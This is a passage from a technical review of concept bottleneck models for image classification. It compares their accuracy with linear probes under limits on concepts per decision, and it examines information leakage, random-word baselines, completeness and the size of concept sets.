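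Limiting NEC especially disadvantages methods with a dense final layer. In LM4CV, the method of Yan and colleagues, every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves five concepts for all of ImageNet. Accuracy on CLIP features fell to 3.77%. This figure fairly measures what five concepts can do in that design, but nobody would build the model with so few.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis et al., 2026) raises a different objection, which is that when there are few classes, NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. Three classes at NEC 5 can use at most 15 concepts in total. Yet images within a class can vary widely. ImageNet's pineapples include peeled ones and ones growing in a field, and a model may need separate concepts for each, even though any single photograph requires only some of them.

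De Santis and colleagues therefore count concepts per decision. For image i and class r, the contribution of concept k is the absolute value of its score times its weight:

u_k = |score_k × weight_k|

Sort the contributions from largest to smallest, and let n(i, r) be the smallest number of them whose sum reaches a share τ of the total. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average over all N images and C classes:

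NCC = (1/(N × C)) Σ_i Σ_r n(i, r)

Suppose five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and τ is 95%. The total is 10, so the target is 9.5.

| Concepts counted | Sum of contributions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 80% |
| 3 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 4 | 9.6 | 96% |

This decision needs four concepts, or three at 90% coverage. NEC would count all five weights, however little the last one matters.

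NCC has weaknesses too. The uncounted 5% can still determine the choice between two similar birds when the decision is close. NCC is also averaged over all classes, including the hundreds that the model rejects for any given image, so the explanation of the predicted class can involve more than five concepts at NCC 5. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can compute NCC for the predicted class alone, which would be closer to what a user reads.

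In practice, NCC seems to be a looser limit than NEC. De Santis and colleagues measured 62.20% accuracy on ImageNet and 58.08% on CUB for a label-free CBM at NCC 5, a few points higher than Srivastava and colleagues found at NEC 5.

### The gap at about five concepts per decision

Methods can be compared more fairly when the number of concepts is fixed. The table shows the 2026 results of De Santis and colleagues at 95% coverage. The "average" columns show the mean accuracy across NCC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

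| Method | Backbone | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | ResNet | 76.67% | n/a | 76.15% | n/a |
| Mechanistic CBM | ResNet | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | ResNet | 69.12% | 72.25% | too costly | too costly |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet | 58.08% | 71.09% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| *Discover-then-Name* | CLIP, transformer | 48.12% | 66.19% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
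| *Discover-then-Name* | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 48.98% | 46.71% | 57.24% |

"ResNet" means a ResNet-18 trained on birds in the CUB results and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the ImageNet results. For the ResNet rows, subtracting a model's accuracy from the top row's gives a real gap. The Mechanistic CBM is 3.0 points behind on CUB and 4.0 on ImageNet. The label-free CBM is 18.6 points behind on CUB and 14.0 on ImageNet.

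Longer explanations improve the label-free CBM's accuracy much more than the Mechanistic CBM's. Averaged over all six limits, the label-free CBM scores 13 points higher on CUB than at NCC 5, so most of its deficit at NCC 5 comes from keeping explanations short. The Mechanistic CBM gains half a point on CUB and 1.5 points on ImageNet. Its remaining gap of about 2.5 points on both datasets doesn't close with more concepts, at least up to an average of 30.

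The *Discover-then-Name* rows call for more caution because that method only runs on CLIP. The gap between its accuracy and a ResNet's therefore combines the accuracy lost by using concepts with the difference between backbones. Replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with its transformer raised the method's ImageNet accuracy by 13.5 points at NCC 5. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar effect on CUB, where VLG-CBM scored 75.79% at NEC 5 with the bird-trained ResNet-18 and 60.38% with CLIP's ResNet-50. Some of the apparent accuracy gap on CUB arises because CLIP, which was not trained specifically for that task, is weaker at recognizing birds.

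VLG-CBM appears in modified form. The original reached 73.15% on ImageNet at NEC 5, and its figures on both datasets would put it ahead of the Mechanistic CBM. But De Santis and colleagues left it out after finding that random words worked just as well as its concepts, which are labeled in a way that depends on the image's class. The modified version searches every image for every concept, which required too much computation for ImageNet.

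The Mechanistic CBM's figures are averages over three training runs, with a spread of about 0.1 to 0.2 points. All three runs used the same GPT-4.1 labels, so the spread doesn't include any variation from relabelling the images. The comparison comes from the team that designed both the winning method and the measure, but the margin over the label-free CBM is too wide for that to matter much.

### Learning from the probe, and better encoders

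Training a CBM to imitate a linear probe can narrow the accuracy gap between them. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) introduces CBM-Suite, a set of tools built around this and several other changes. The model broadly follows the label-free CBM, but its concept layer is a small two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

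The imitation happens in the final layer, through a technique called distillation. Its training loss is

loss = α × (error on the true labels + sparsity penalty) + β × (disagreement with the probe)

The probe's output holds more information than a label. For a photograph of a leopard, a probe might give 60% to leopard, 30% to jaguar and 10% to lion. The label only identifies the animal as a leopard, while distillation also teaches the CBM that jaguar is more likely than lion. A temperature setting flattens both models' probabilities during training so that the smaller probabilities carry more weight.

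| Dataset | CBM without distillation | With distillation | Linear probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

ImageNet100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Distillation helped on both datasets, over ten runs each, but left gaps of 5.8 and 11.9 points. Tapli and colleagues add that distilled models need further tests for leakage, since the probe might lead the final layer to use class information unrelated to the concepts' names.

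These results used one vision-language model, SAIL, to score the concepts. Tapli and colleagues then tried 16 combinations of four backbones and four scoring models on ImageNet100. The ResNet result with SAIL is almost the same as the distilled one above, so all 16 results presumably include distillation.

| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM with SAIL | CBM with FLAIR | CBM with CLIP | CBM with SigLIP |
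|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 85.56% | 87.00% | 89.16% | 90.12% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 89.28% | 89.68% | 92.22% | 91.74% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 88.40% | 90.08% | 93.66% | 93.68% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% | 93.84% | 95.84% | 96.14% |

The table suggests that the scoring model affects the gap more than the backbone does. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more, which is true for accuracy. With the ResNet, changing the scorer from SAIL to SigLIP shrinks the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2, a bigger improvement than distillation brought. With SigLIP as the scorer, changing the backbone moves the gap only between 1.2 and 0.4 points.

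The best combination's 0.4-point gap (96.14% against 96.56%) also looks smaller than it is because both models make few errors. The CBM makes 12% more errors than the probe. The strongest encoder has therefore barely narrowed the gap in relative terms, since the ResNet with SigLIP, which is 1.2 points behind, makes 14% more.

The gap of 0.4 points here isn't comparable to the Mechanistic CBM's 4.0, because none of these models had to keep to a fixed NEC or NCC and there were a tenth as many classes.

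On full datasets, a concept model with a strong encoder can be more accurate than older opaque networks. With Perception Encoder, CBM-Suite scored 54.64% on Places365, six points above the opaque ResNet-50 in the 2023 table, and 81.56% on ImageNet, five points above. These comparisons are a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by using concepts, which would require a probe on the same encoder. On CUB, CBM-Suite reached 86.73% with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on birds, ten points more than the opaque ResNet-18 in the other studies. The most likely explanation seems to be a better-trained starting network, but the gap can't be calculated without that network's probe accuracy.

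### Parity on small tasks

*AnyBottle* (Stammer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a general claim of parity. It compares its results with those of an opaque teacher network, which has one hidden layer of 512 units and also guides the choice of concepts. The teacher uses frozen features from CLIP-DINOiser, a variant of CLIP, for images and from the language model Gemma-2-2B for text. It is therefore a slightly stronger version of the linear probe, with no fine-tuning of the backbone. The table gives the difference from the teacher in balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

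| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Difference from the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easy ImageNet classes) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 10 | 37 | −1.8 ± 0.3 |
| Machines-15 (vehicles and machines) | 15 | 110 | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 ± 0.4 |
| AG News (news articles by topic) | 4 | 94 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |

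The difference is at most 0.3 points on four of the six datasets. The test sets for dogs, machines and the mixed classes have only 50 photographs per class, so a difference of 0.3 points on Machines-15 is about two photographs out of 750, and the 1.8 points on dog breeds are about nine out of 500. On dog breeds, the concept model matched its teacher on the validation images, which were also used to decide when to stop searching for concepts, but fell behind on the test images.

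A concept model can outperform its teacher, as on flowers, possibly because the two receive slightly different inputs. The teacher uses the average of the features over all patches of an image, while each concept score is the highest activation in any single patch. A small marking on one petal could produce a high concept score but barely change the average. So although a bottleneck can only remove information from its input, the teacher's accuracy is not a strict upper limit, and matching it doesn't prove that the concepts captured all the information in the backbone.

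The measured gap also depends on how good the teacher is. In a second experiment on AG News, Stammer and colleagues used a smaller language model, Gemma-3-1B, as the teacher and simply asked it to name the topic. It scored about 70%, and AnyBottle matched it with 30 concepts. A linear classifier on all the SAE units reached 88%, about 18 points higher than both.

The other reservation is the number of concepts AnyBottle uses. Its final layer lets each class draw on the whole list, so a decision between ten kinds of object may involve up to 34 concepts, and one between flowers up to 166. Many will be inactive for any given image, and on Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20 the first 27 or fewer are enough for 90% of the model's final accuracy. But these results are not at NCC 5, and the ImageNet subsets have at most 20 classes. They support the view that a few dozen well-chosen concepts can replace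 an opaque classifier on an easy task. The Mechanistic CBM's 4.0-point gap is better evidence on whether five could do so on a thousand classes.

### Parity on the whole of ImageNet

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reports near-parity on all 1,000 classes. The method arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. For a photograph of a bowler, the model assigns a probability of 99.99% to the sports branch and 99.91% to bowling within that branch, then multiplies the two to get 99.90%. Concepts on other branches have almost no effect on the result.

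They compared this model with a linear probe and ordinary, flat CBMs on the same features, which are 512 numbers per image from a small version of CLIP. The flat model in the table is their version of LaBo, Yang and colleagues' method, with the same total number of concepts as the tree.

| Dataset | Total concepts | Linear probe | Flat CBM (LaBo) | Concept Flow Model | Gap of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
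| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 94.59% | 90.93% | 91.59% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 77.53% | 70.98% | 72.29% | 5.2 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 95.00% | 84.62% | 84.60% | 10.4 |
| CUB | 400 | 71.68% | 65.13% | 65.68% | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 75.25% | 69.86% | 70.79% | 4.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.03% | 72.86% | 72.88% | 0.2 |

The number of concepts, rather than how well they describe the classes, probably explains why the gap almost disappears with ImageNet's thousand classes but not with ten. ImageNet is the only row where the concepts outnumber the 512 features. Each CLIP score is a weighted sum of those features, and 1,000 different sums are generally enough to recover all 512 values. A final layer with enough weights can then do whatever the probe does. The other rows have fewer sums than features, so some information must be lost.

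The models behind the ImageNet figure also used many concepts per class, an average of 868 for the flat CBM and 339 for the tree. When Wang and Paschke limited the number of concepts per class on CIFAR-10, a gap reappeared or widened. A post-hoc CBM's accuracy fell from 91.36% with 57 concepts per class to 85.85% with five, almost nine points below the probe. The tree did much better with five, reaching 90.66%, about four points below the probe.

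They also ran the flat ImageNet model with random dictionary phrases in place of the concepts. It scored 72.82%.

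## Why do random words sometimes work as well as real concepts?

Wang and Paschke's flat ImageNet model scored 72.86% with its 1,000 real concepts and 0.04 points lower with random phrases in their place. Since the names made almost no difference, the information that separates the classes must have reached the final layer some other way, an effect researchers call leakage.

### What counts as leakage

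A concept score leaks when it carries information that a correct yes-or-no judgement of the concept would not. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it with mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C_i is the true presence or absence of concept i, Ĉ_i is the model's score for it and Y is the class, then the two forms are

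task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

An invented example with four equally common species contains both.

| Species | Striped chest? | Yellow beak? | Score for "striped chest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | no | 0.7 |
| C | no | yes | 0.3 |
| D | no | no | 0.1 |

Knowing whether the chest is striped halves the number of possible species, which is 1 bit of information. The score identifies the exact species, which is 2 bits, so the task leakage is 1 bit. The score also reveals the colour of the beak, although stripes alone provide no information about it. Checking concept accuracy would not detect either leak, because a cut-off at 0.5 classifies every chest correctly.

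Leakage tends to increase when the concepts alone aren't enough to predict the class. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared models trained on complete and incomplete concept sets and found more leakage with the incomplete set in 14 of 15 cases. A final layer too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 cases, because training then pushes the relationships that layer can't represent into the concept scores. This second mechanism works only if class labels influence the concept layer. Most label-free methods freeze the concept layer before training the final one, so their leakage has to come from class information already in the backbone's features or in the machine-made concept labels.

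Both definitions require the true value of each concept, which label-free methods usually don't have. So researchers often use a cruder test. They replace the concept names with nonsense and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Two linear layers make one

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues computes

class totals = W_F (W_c f(x)) + b_F = (W_F W_c) f(x) + b_F

The product W_F W_c is a single matrix with the same shape as a linear probe's weights. If some choice of W_F makes that product equal to the probe's weights, the CBM can match the probe's predictions exactly.

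Suppose there are two features and two concepts, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) in W_c, and the probe's weights for one class are (1, −1). The final weights a and b then have to satisfy

a + 3b = 1

2a + b = −1

The solution is a = −0.8 and b = 0.6, since −0.8 × (1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1, −1). An image with features (2, 1) has concept scores of 4 and 7. Their weighted sum is −0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 1, which equals the probe's score of 2 − 1 = 1.

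The equations have a solution for any target because the two rows point in different directions. If the second row were (2, 4), it would be a multiple of the first, and no weights would give (1, −1). In general, a backbone with d features needs d linearly independent concept rows. A dense final layer on top of them can then reproduce every linear probe, whatever the rows are named.

In 2023, Yan and colleagues tested random words as concepts on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, using a version of CLIP with 512 features. They made each concept from one to five random English words. With 512 concepts, the random words classified birds as well as GPT-3's phrases did. With 256 they did nearly as well, and with 64 their accuracy fell sharply. Yan and colleagues suggested that CLIP's vectors for random phrases are almost perpendicular to one another, so 512 of them preserve all the information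 in the image features. Linear independence is enough to preserve it, but nearly perpendicular vectors also let the classifier recover the features without extreme weights.

They also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random words when there were many concepts but better when there were few. The phrases are so similar that each adds little new information, but they describe something a bird can have. Meaning therefore did matter when there were few concepts.

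### A concept layer with no training at all

Srivastava and colleagues proved that the concept layer doesn't even need words. In their theorem, W_c has k rows for d features, and every entry is an independent random draw from a standard normal distribution. Take any linear function of the features, with weights w, and approximate it as well as possible with a linear function of the k random scores. The expected squared error E(k) then satisfies

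E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ_max is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. The bound shrinks in a straight line because k random directions capture, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of w. With 512 features, 256 random rows halve it.

The theorem assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others, that both layers are linear, and that the final layer can give any weight to every concept. It limits the error in the class totals, not the number of wrong answers. A prediction changes only if the error is large enough to give a different class the highest total, so accuracy can be close to the probe's well before k reaches d. Consistent with this, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy with random directions approaches that of an unconstrained classifier as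 the number of directions grows. Post-hoc CBMs with learned concepts were only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

The third assumption fails when the final layer is sparse. Reproducing a probe on 512 features can take 512 non-zero weights per class, and a layer limited to five per class can combine only five rows for each class. Srivastava and colleagues measured how well an untrained concept layer performs under such limits. The table compares it with a label-free CBM, first at an average of five weights per class and then averaged over limits from 5 to 30.

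| Dataset and backbone | Untrained, 5 weights | Label-free CBM, 5 weights | Untrained, average | Label-free CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 77.45% | 85.43% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 39.63% | 62.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 61.97% | 67.92% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 40.13% | 52.70% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 73.44% | 69.11% |

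Sparsity lowers the untrained layer's accuracy a lot, which is why Srivastava and colleagues recommend reporting results at five weights per class. But with only five random mixtures of features per class, the classifier still gets 41% of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

In the last row, the untrained layer beats the label-free CBM by 15 points. The backbone in that row has already learned to separate the 200 species, so even random mixtures of its features contain a lot of class information. The label-free CBM trains its units to match CLIP's scores, and CLIP is weaker on birds, so this training probably discards some of that information.

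### Do linear models bypass their concepts?

Tapli and colleagues conclude from the algebra that CBMs with two linear layers bypass the concept layer entirely. In experiments on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50, they tested irrelevant concept sets, including one from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, with terms such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate", and one of 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "gsankm". Linear CBMs scored over 85% with either set, compared with about 88% in an ablation with relevant concepts and 91.3% for the linear probe.

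The conditions of the linearity argument hold here because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and there are more strings than that. They don't hold for every linear CBM. The label-free CBM for CUB has 211 concepts and 512 features, so it can't reproduce most linear probes on those features. The ImageNet version has more than enough concepts, but its sparse layer allows only about 35 weights per class. Its accuracy is 4.2 points below the opaque network's, or about 16 points below at five weights per class, whereas it would match that network if it bypassed its concepts.

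"Bypass" is also a misleading word, because all the information still goes through the concept scores, and every class total is an exact sum of their contributions. A linear unit can also detect red heads well, so the linearity argument shows only that high accuracy doesn't require the scores to match their names.

Tapli and colleagues address this problem with a ReLU between the two layers of their concept encoder. With the ReLU, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. The results with random strings also varied more from run to run.

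That is much closer to what should happen when the concepts are meaningless, but the model still classified roughly 60% of the images correctly, with 100 classes to choose from. The ReLU also doesn't remove the linearity problem, because it sits before the encoder's second layer. That layer and the final classifier still multiply into one matrix, which now acts on the encoder's hidden units instead of the backbone's features. Accuracy probably fell because the hidden units had learned to predict a vision-language model's scores for meaningless strings, which made them poorly suited to telling animals apart.

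The ReLU also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27% without distillation, and distillation recovered only part of the loss. Tapli and colleagues warn that distilled models need further tests for leakage. That warning also applies to their own test of random strings, because its non-linear model was distilled.

They also propose a way to reject a bad concept set before training. For each image, a vision-language model scores all the concepts. After standardising the scores, one keeps the 100 highest and turns them into shares p_j that add up to 1, using a softmax. The measure is the entropy of those shares:

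H = −Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy is 0 if one concept has the whole share and log 100, about 4.61, if all 100 concepts have equal shares. Lower values are better, assuming that a good concept set describes an image with a few strongly active concepts. The table gives average entropies with two scoring models, SAIL and CLIP.

| Concept set | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, SAIL | CUB, CLIP |
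|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the dataset | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

With SAIL on ImageNet100, the relevant set has the same entropy as an even spread over 39 concepts, and the Roman-law set has the same entropy as an even spread over 90. With CLIP, the difference disappears. On CUB, CLIP gives the Roman-law terms a lower entropy than the human-written bird attributes. These figures don't support the claim by Tapli and colleagues that the separation is clear across all the models they tried, though the paper does warn that no single threshold works for every scoring model. A second version of the measure, which averages the scores over each class first, has the same problem with CLIP. This limits the usefulness of both versions, since label-free methods use CLIP more than any other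 model.

### When the labels already contain the class

Leakage can also come from the concept labels, and sparsity does not prevent this. VLG-CBM is a clear example because its detector looks for a concept only in images of classes whose concept lists include it.

De Santis and colleagues tested the consequences on CUB. They replaced each concept with a random word prefixed with "bird", as in "bird pizza", and kept the assignment of concepts to classes. The prefix made the detector more likely to find something. With these random concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the opaque network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per decision (an NCC of about 1.5), as it did with its real concepts.

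Suppose "bird pizza" is only on the goldfinch's list. The detector looks for it only in goldfinch photographs and draws a box in some of them, so the label is 1 only for goldfinches. A unit trained on these labels learns to detect goldfinches, and the final layer needs one weight to predict the class from that unit. VLG-CBM's high accuracy with few concepts, which looked like a strength under the usual measures, is therefore not evidence that the model uses the concepts it names.

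De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random words, and again depended on how many concepts each decision could use. Real concepts did slightly better than random ones when that number was small. The modified model's concept scores also agreed poorly with the detector's labels on test images, with an AUROC of 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Since the model predicts its concepts this badly but still identifies most birds, it must be getting much of its class information from something other than the named properties.

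De Santis and colleagues' own Mechanistic CBM did better in the same test, but only with short explanations. Its real concepts clearly beat random words at three to five concepts per decision, and the difference nearly vanished at ten or more. The researchers acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts doesn't eliminate leakage, since models using random words are still far more accurate than chance.

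### Is leakage a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts is rarely complete, so the image X usually contains information about the class Y that the true concepts C leave out, which means I(Y; X | C) > 0. A model without leakage can't use that information, however well it is trained. Label-free lists have the same problem, because they contain only concepts that language can express and foundation models can recognise.

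The main experiment uses only 22 concepts for CUB. A CBM trained to leak as little as possible classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, because its training included an extra penalty, L_int, the classification loss computed with every concept set to its true value.

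Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The leaked part of the representation must contain the class information that the concepts miss (sufficiency), and the information about each concept must stay in the part that a correction changes (localisation). To check whether the hybrid used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the low-leakage model. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two low-leakage models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra penalty shared 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

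These results make it hard to argue that leakage always ruins a CBM, but they don't answer the objection that the explanation misstates the reason for the decision. If a list of 22 concepts supports 48% accuracy and the model reaches 73%, many of its correct answers depend on something not on the list. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list limits any concept model, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But the hybrid's concepts explain less of its behavior than those of the low-leakage model, which account for nearly everything that model does, including its mistakes.

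The location of the leak also matters. A hybrid model could at least show the contribution of its unnamed units as a separate bar in the explanation. When the extra information is inside a score called "striped chest", all of it appears in the chart as evidence of stripes, and the reader has no way to tell. Label-free models mostly leak through named scores like this one.

False reasons could do harm, because people use a model's concepts to judge whether to trust it. In Bogani and colleagues' study of fraudulent emails, participants correctly classified 68% of the emails the model got wrong when they could see its concepts, and 55% when they saw only its answer. That model had learned its concepts from labels in the dataset. Concept names unrelated to what it detected would have been a poor guide to its errors.

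Correcting a concept can also make a prediction worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In an invented example, a model grading arthritis from a knee x-ray misses bone spurs, which should add 1 to the grade, but an unnamed unit happens to add that 1 instead. The predicted grade of 2 is right. If a doctor notices the spurs and corrects the concept, the unnamed unit still adds its 1, and the grade rises to 3.

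The proof is consistent with the earlier argument, since Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections. The practical finding is more troublesome, because Verghese and colleagues report that L_int reduces the harm when someone corrects every concept but doesn't reliably prevent it when they correct only a few, as a busy user would. Adding a second penalty, for corrections that increase the loss along the way, made such harm much rarer and smaller.

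There is also evidence that leakage can be reduced without lowering accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalised concept scores that held more information about the image than necessary. On CUB, this raised class accuracy for every type of CBM they tried, usually by one to five points. On a dataset of animals, it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. The best CUB model still scored only 77.8%, compared with 91.9% for their opaque network, so reducing leakage didn't supply the information that the concepts lacked.

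All three studies train with concept labels, and L_int needs a true value for each concept. A label-free model would have to use CLIP's estimates instead, and could learn to respond well to wrong corrections. The defence of leakage is therefore strongest for models with a short, reliable, human-labelled list of concepts and a declared side channel, and much weaker for a label-free model with thousands of unchecked concept names.

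### How to read a small gap

If a CBM's accuracy is within a percentage point of a linear probe's, its concept scores preserve nearly all the class information that the probe uses. CBMs built on nonsense words can be just as accurate, so this accuracy isn't evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

A better test is to compare the real concepts with an equal number of random ones, under the same limit on concepts per decision. By that standard, we can learn almost nothing about Wang and Paschke's concepts from their near-parity on ImageNet. The label-free CBM, with five weights per class, has a much larger gap on ImageNet, but its result is more encouraging because its accuracy is 19 points above that of an untrained layer. Tapli and colleagues ran their random-string test with a ResNet-50 and SAIL, not with the stronger encoders that came within 0.4 points of a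 probe, so it is unclear how much the stronger encoders' result depends on the concepts.

The random-word test doesn't apply to methods that name their concepts last, such as *AnyBottle*, because shuffling the names would leave the accuracy exactly the same. *AnyBottle* matches its opaque teacher on ten easy ImageNet classes with 34 units, far fewer than the backbone has features. So few units can be enough because a linear classifier for ten classes uses at most ten directions in feature space, and the selection procedure looks for units that supply what the classifier still lacks.

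Even a wide margin over random words is evidence only about the concept set as a whole, so individual units may still be misnamed. For example, a unit called "antlers" that responds to every deer, with or without antlers, would have the wrong name, but it would help a classifier far more than a unit called "bird pizza".

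## Where is the accuracy lost?

A CBM can lose accuracy because its concept set lacks a property that separates the classes, its concept scores are wrong, or its final layer is too simple to combine them. An invented task shows how much these losses can differ. A bird belongs to species A if it has a crest or an eye-ring but not both, and to species B otherwise. All four combinations of the two features are equally common.

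| Model | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both concepts, correct scores, flexible final layer | 100% |
| "Eye-ring" missing from the concept set | 50% |
| Each score wrong 10% of the time, independently | 82% |
| Linear final layer | 75% |

Knowing about the crest doesn't help predict the species unless the eye-ring is also known. With noisy scores, the prediction is right when both scores are right (81% of the time) or both are wrong (1%). The best a linear layer can do is a rule such as "A if the bird has either feature", which is wrong for birds with both.

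This rule is known as exclusive or (XOR). *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a longer version in which the answer depends on many concepts, and if any one is missing, the others predict the answer no better than guessing. The number of missing concepts is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. A missing concept usually does less harm in real tasks such as identifying birds, where several properties point to the same species.

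### What a bottleneck can preserve

Let F be the backbone's features for an image, S the concept scores computed from them, and Y the class. Because S depends on the image only through F, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(S; Y) ≤ I(F; Y)

I is mutual information, as in the definitions of leakage. Computing the scores can discard information about the class but can't add any. The loss is zero when

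I(F; Y | S) = 0

which means that the features add nothing about the class once the scores are known. This happens if one can compute the features back from the scores. It also happens if the scores discard only what is irrelevant to the class, such as the colour of the sky.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, every image of a class shows the same listed concepts, and exactly two classes have identical lists. The best possible classifier using only these concepts gets the other eight classes right, which is 80% of the images. For the remaining 20%, it has to guess between two classes and gets half right on average, so its accuracy can't exceed 90%. Identifying one of ten classes takes 3.32 bits of information, and the concepts provide 3.12 bits.

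That ceiling applies when the scores are correct yes-or-no values. If a model in this situation reaches 95%, its scores must be leaking extra information, so leakage can hide a missing concept.

The inequality also describes the best possible classifiers, and trained classifiers may not satisfy it. A linear probe fitted to a few hundred images may use its features badly, so a CBM on the same features can beat it.

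Yeh and colleagues turned the idea into a measure called completeness. They take a trained network and ask how much of its accuracy survives if only the concept scores are available. A small network with 500 hidden units learns to map the scores back to the original features, and the rest of the trained network then predicts the class. Completeness is

η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

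In the ten-class example, if the original network is perfect, η = (90 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.89. Because the mapping is flexible, η mostly excludes the accuracy lost to a simple final layer. If η is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts.

A high score doesn't mean that the concepts are understandable. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a network's complete concepts make no sense to people, the network may be making decisions for reasons that are hard to explain. The experiments with random words are another reason for caution, because enough meaningless directions preserve nearly all the information in the features.

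### How large should a concept set be?

Completeness favours long lists, but a longer list also gives the final layer more weights to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, study this trade-off for models built on features like CLIP's. They assume d features that vary equally in all directions, k concepts that are directions among those features, and a target that is an exact linear function of the features with weights w. The misspecification ε is the squared length of the part of w that no combination of the concepts can supply. For n training examples, their theorem gives the expected squared error as

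R_concept = (1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) R_probe + n(1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) ε

where R_probe is the error of a linear model on all the features. The first term favours small concept sets. The second is the cost of what the concepts miss.

However, the formula doesn't quite describe a CBM. The proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices with the product of their pseudoinverses, which is valid only in special cases. The result is the error of a probe that is fitted to all the features and then projected onto the concept directions, whereas a CBM fits its final layer to the concept scores. Suppose there are 512 features, 50 concepts that suffice (ε = 0) and 100 noise-free examples, and w has length 1. The formula then gives an error of 0.66, but a final layer with 50 weights would fit those examples exactly and make no error.

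For normally distributed features and n > k + 1, the standard theory of least squares gives the refitted layer an error of ε(n − 1) / (n − k − 1). The table compares this with the probe's error, 1 − n/d, for the same 512 features and 50 concepts.

| Training examples | Probe | Concepts that suffice (ε = 0) | Concepts that miss a fifth (ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.23 |
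| 512 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's conclusion still holds after the correction. An incomplete concept set can help when examples are scarce, because it rules out most of the wrong answers in advance. It hurts accuracy when there are enough examples to learn the rest from the features.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. They had GPT-4 propose concepts and used a filter to select sets of 20, 30 and 50. Smaller sets did better with fewer than about 100 training images, and larger sets did better with more than about 200.

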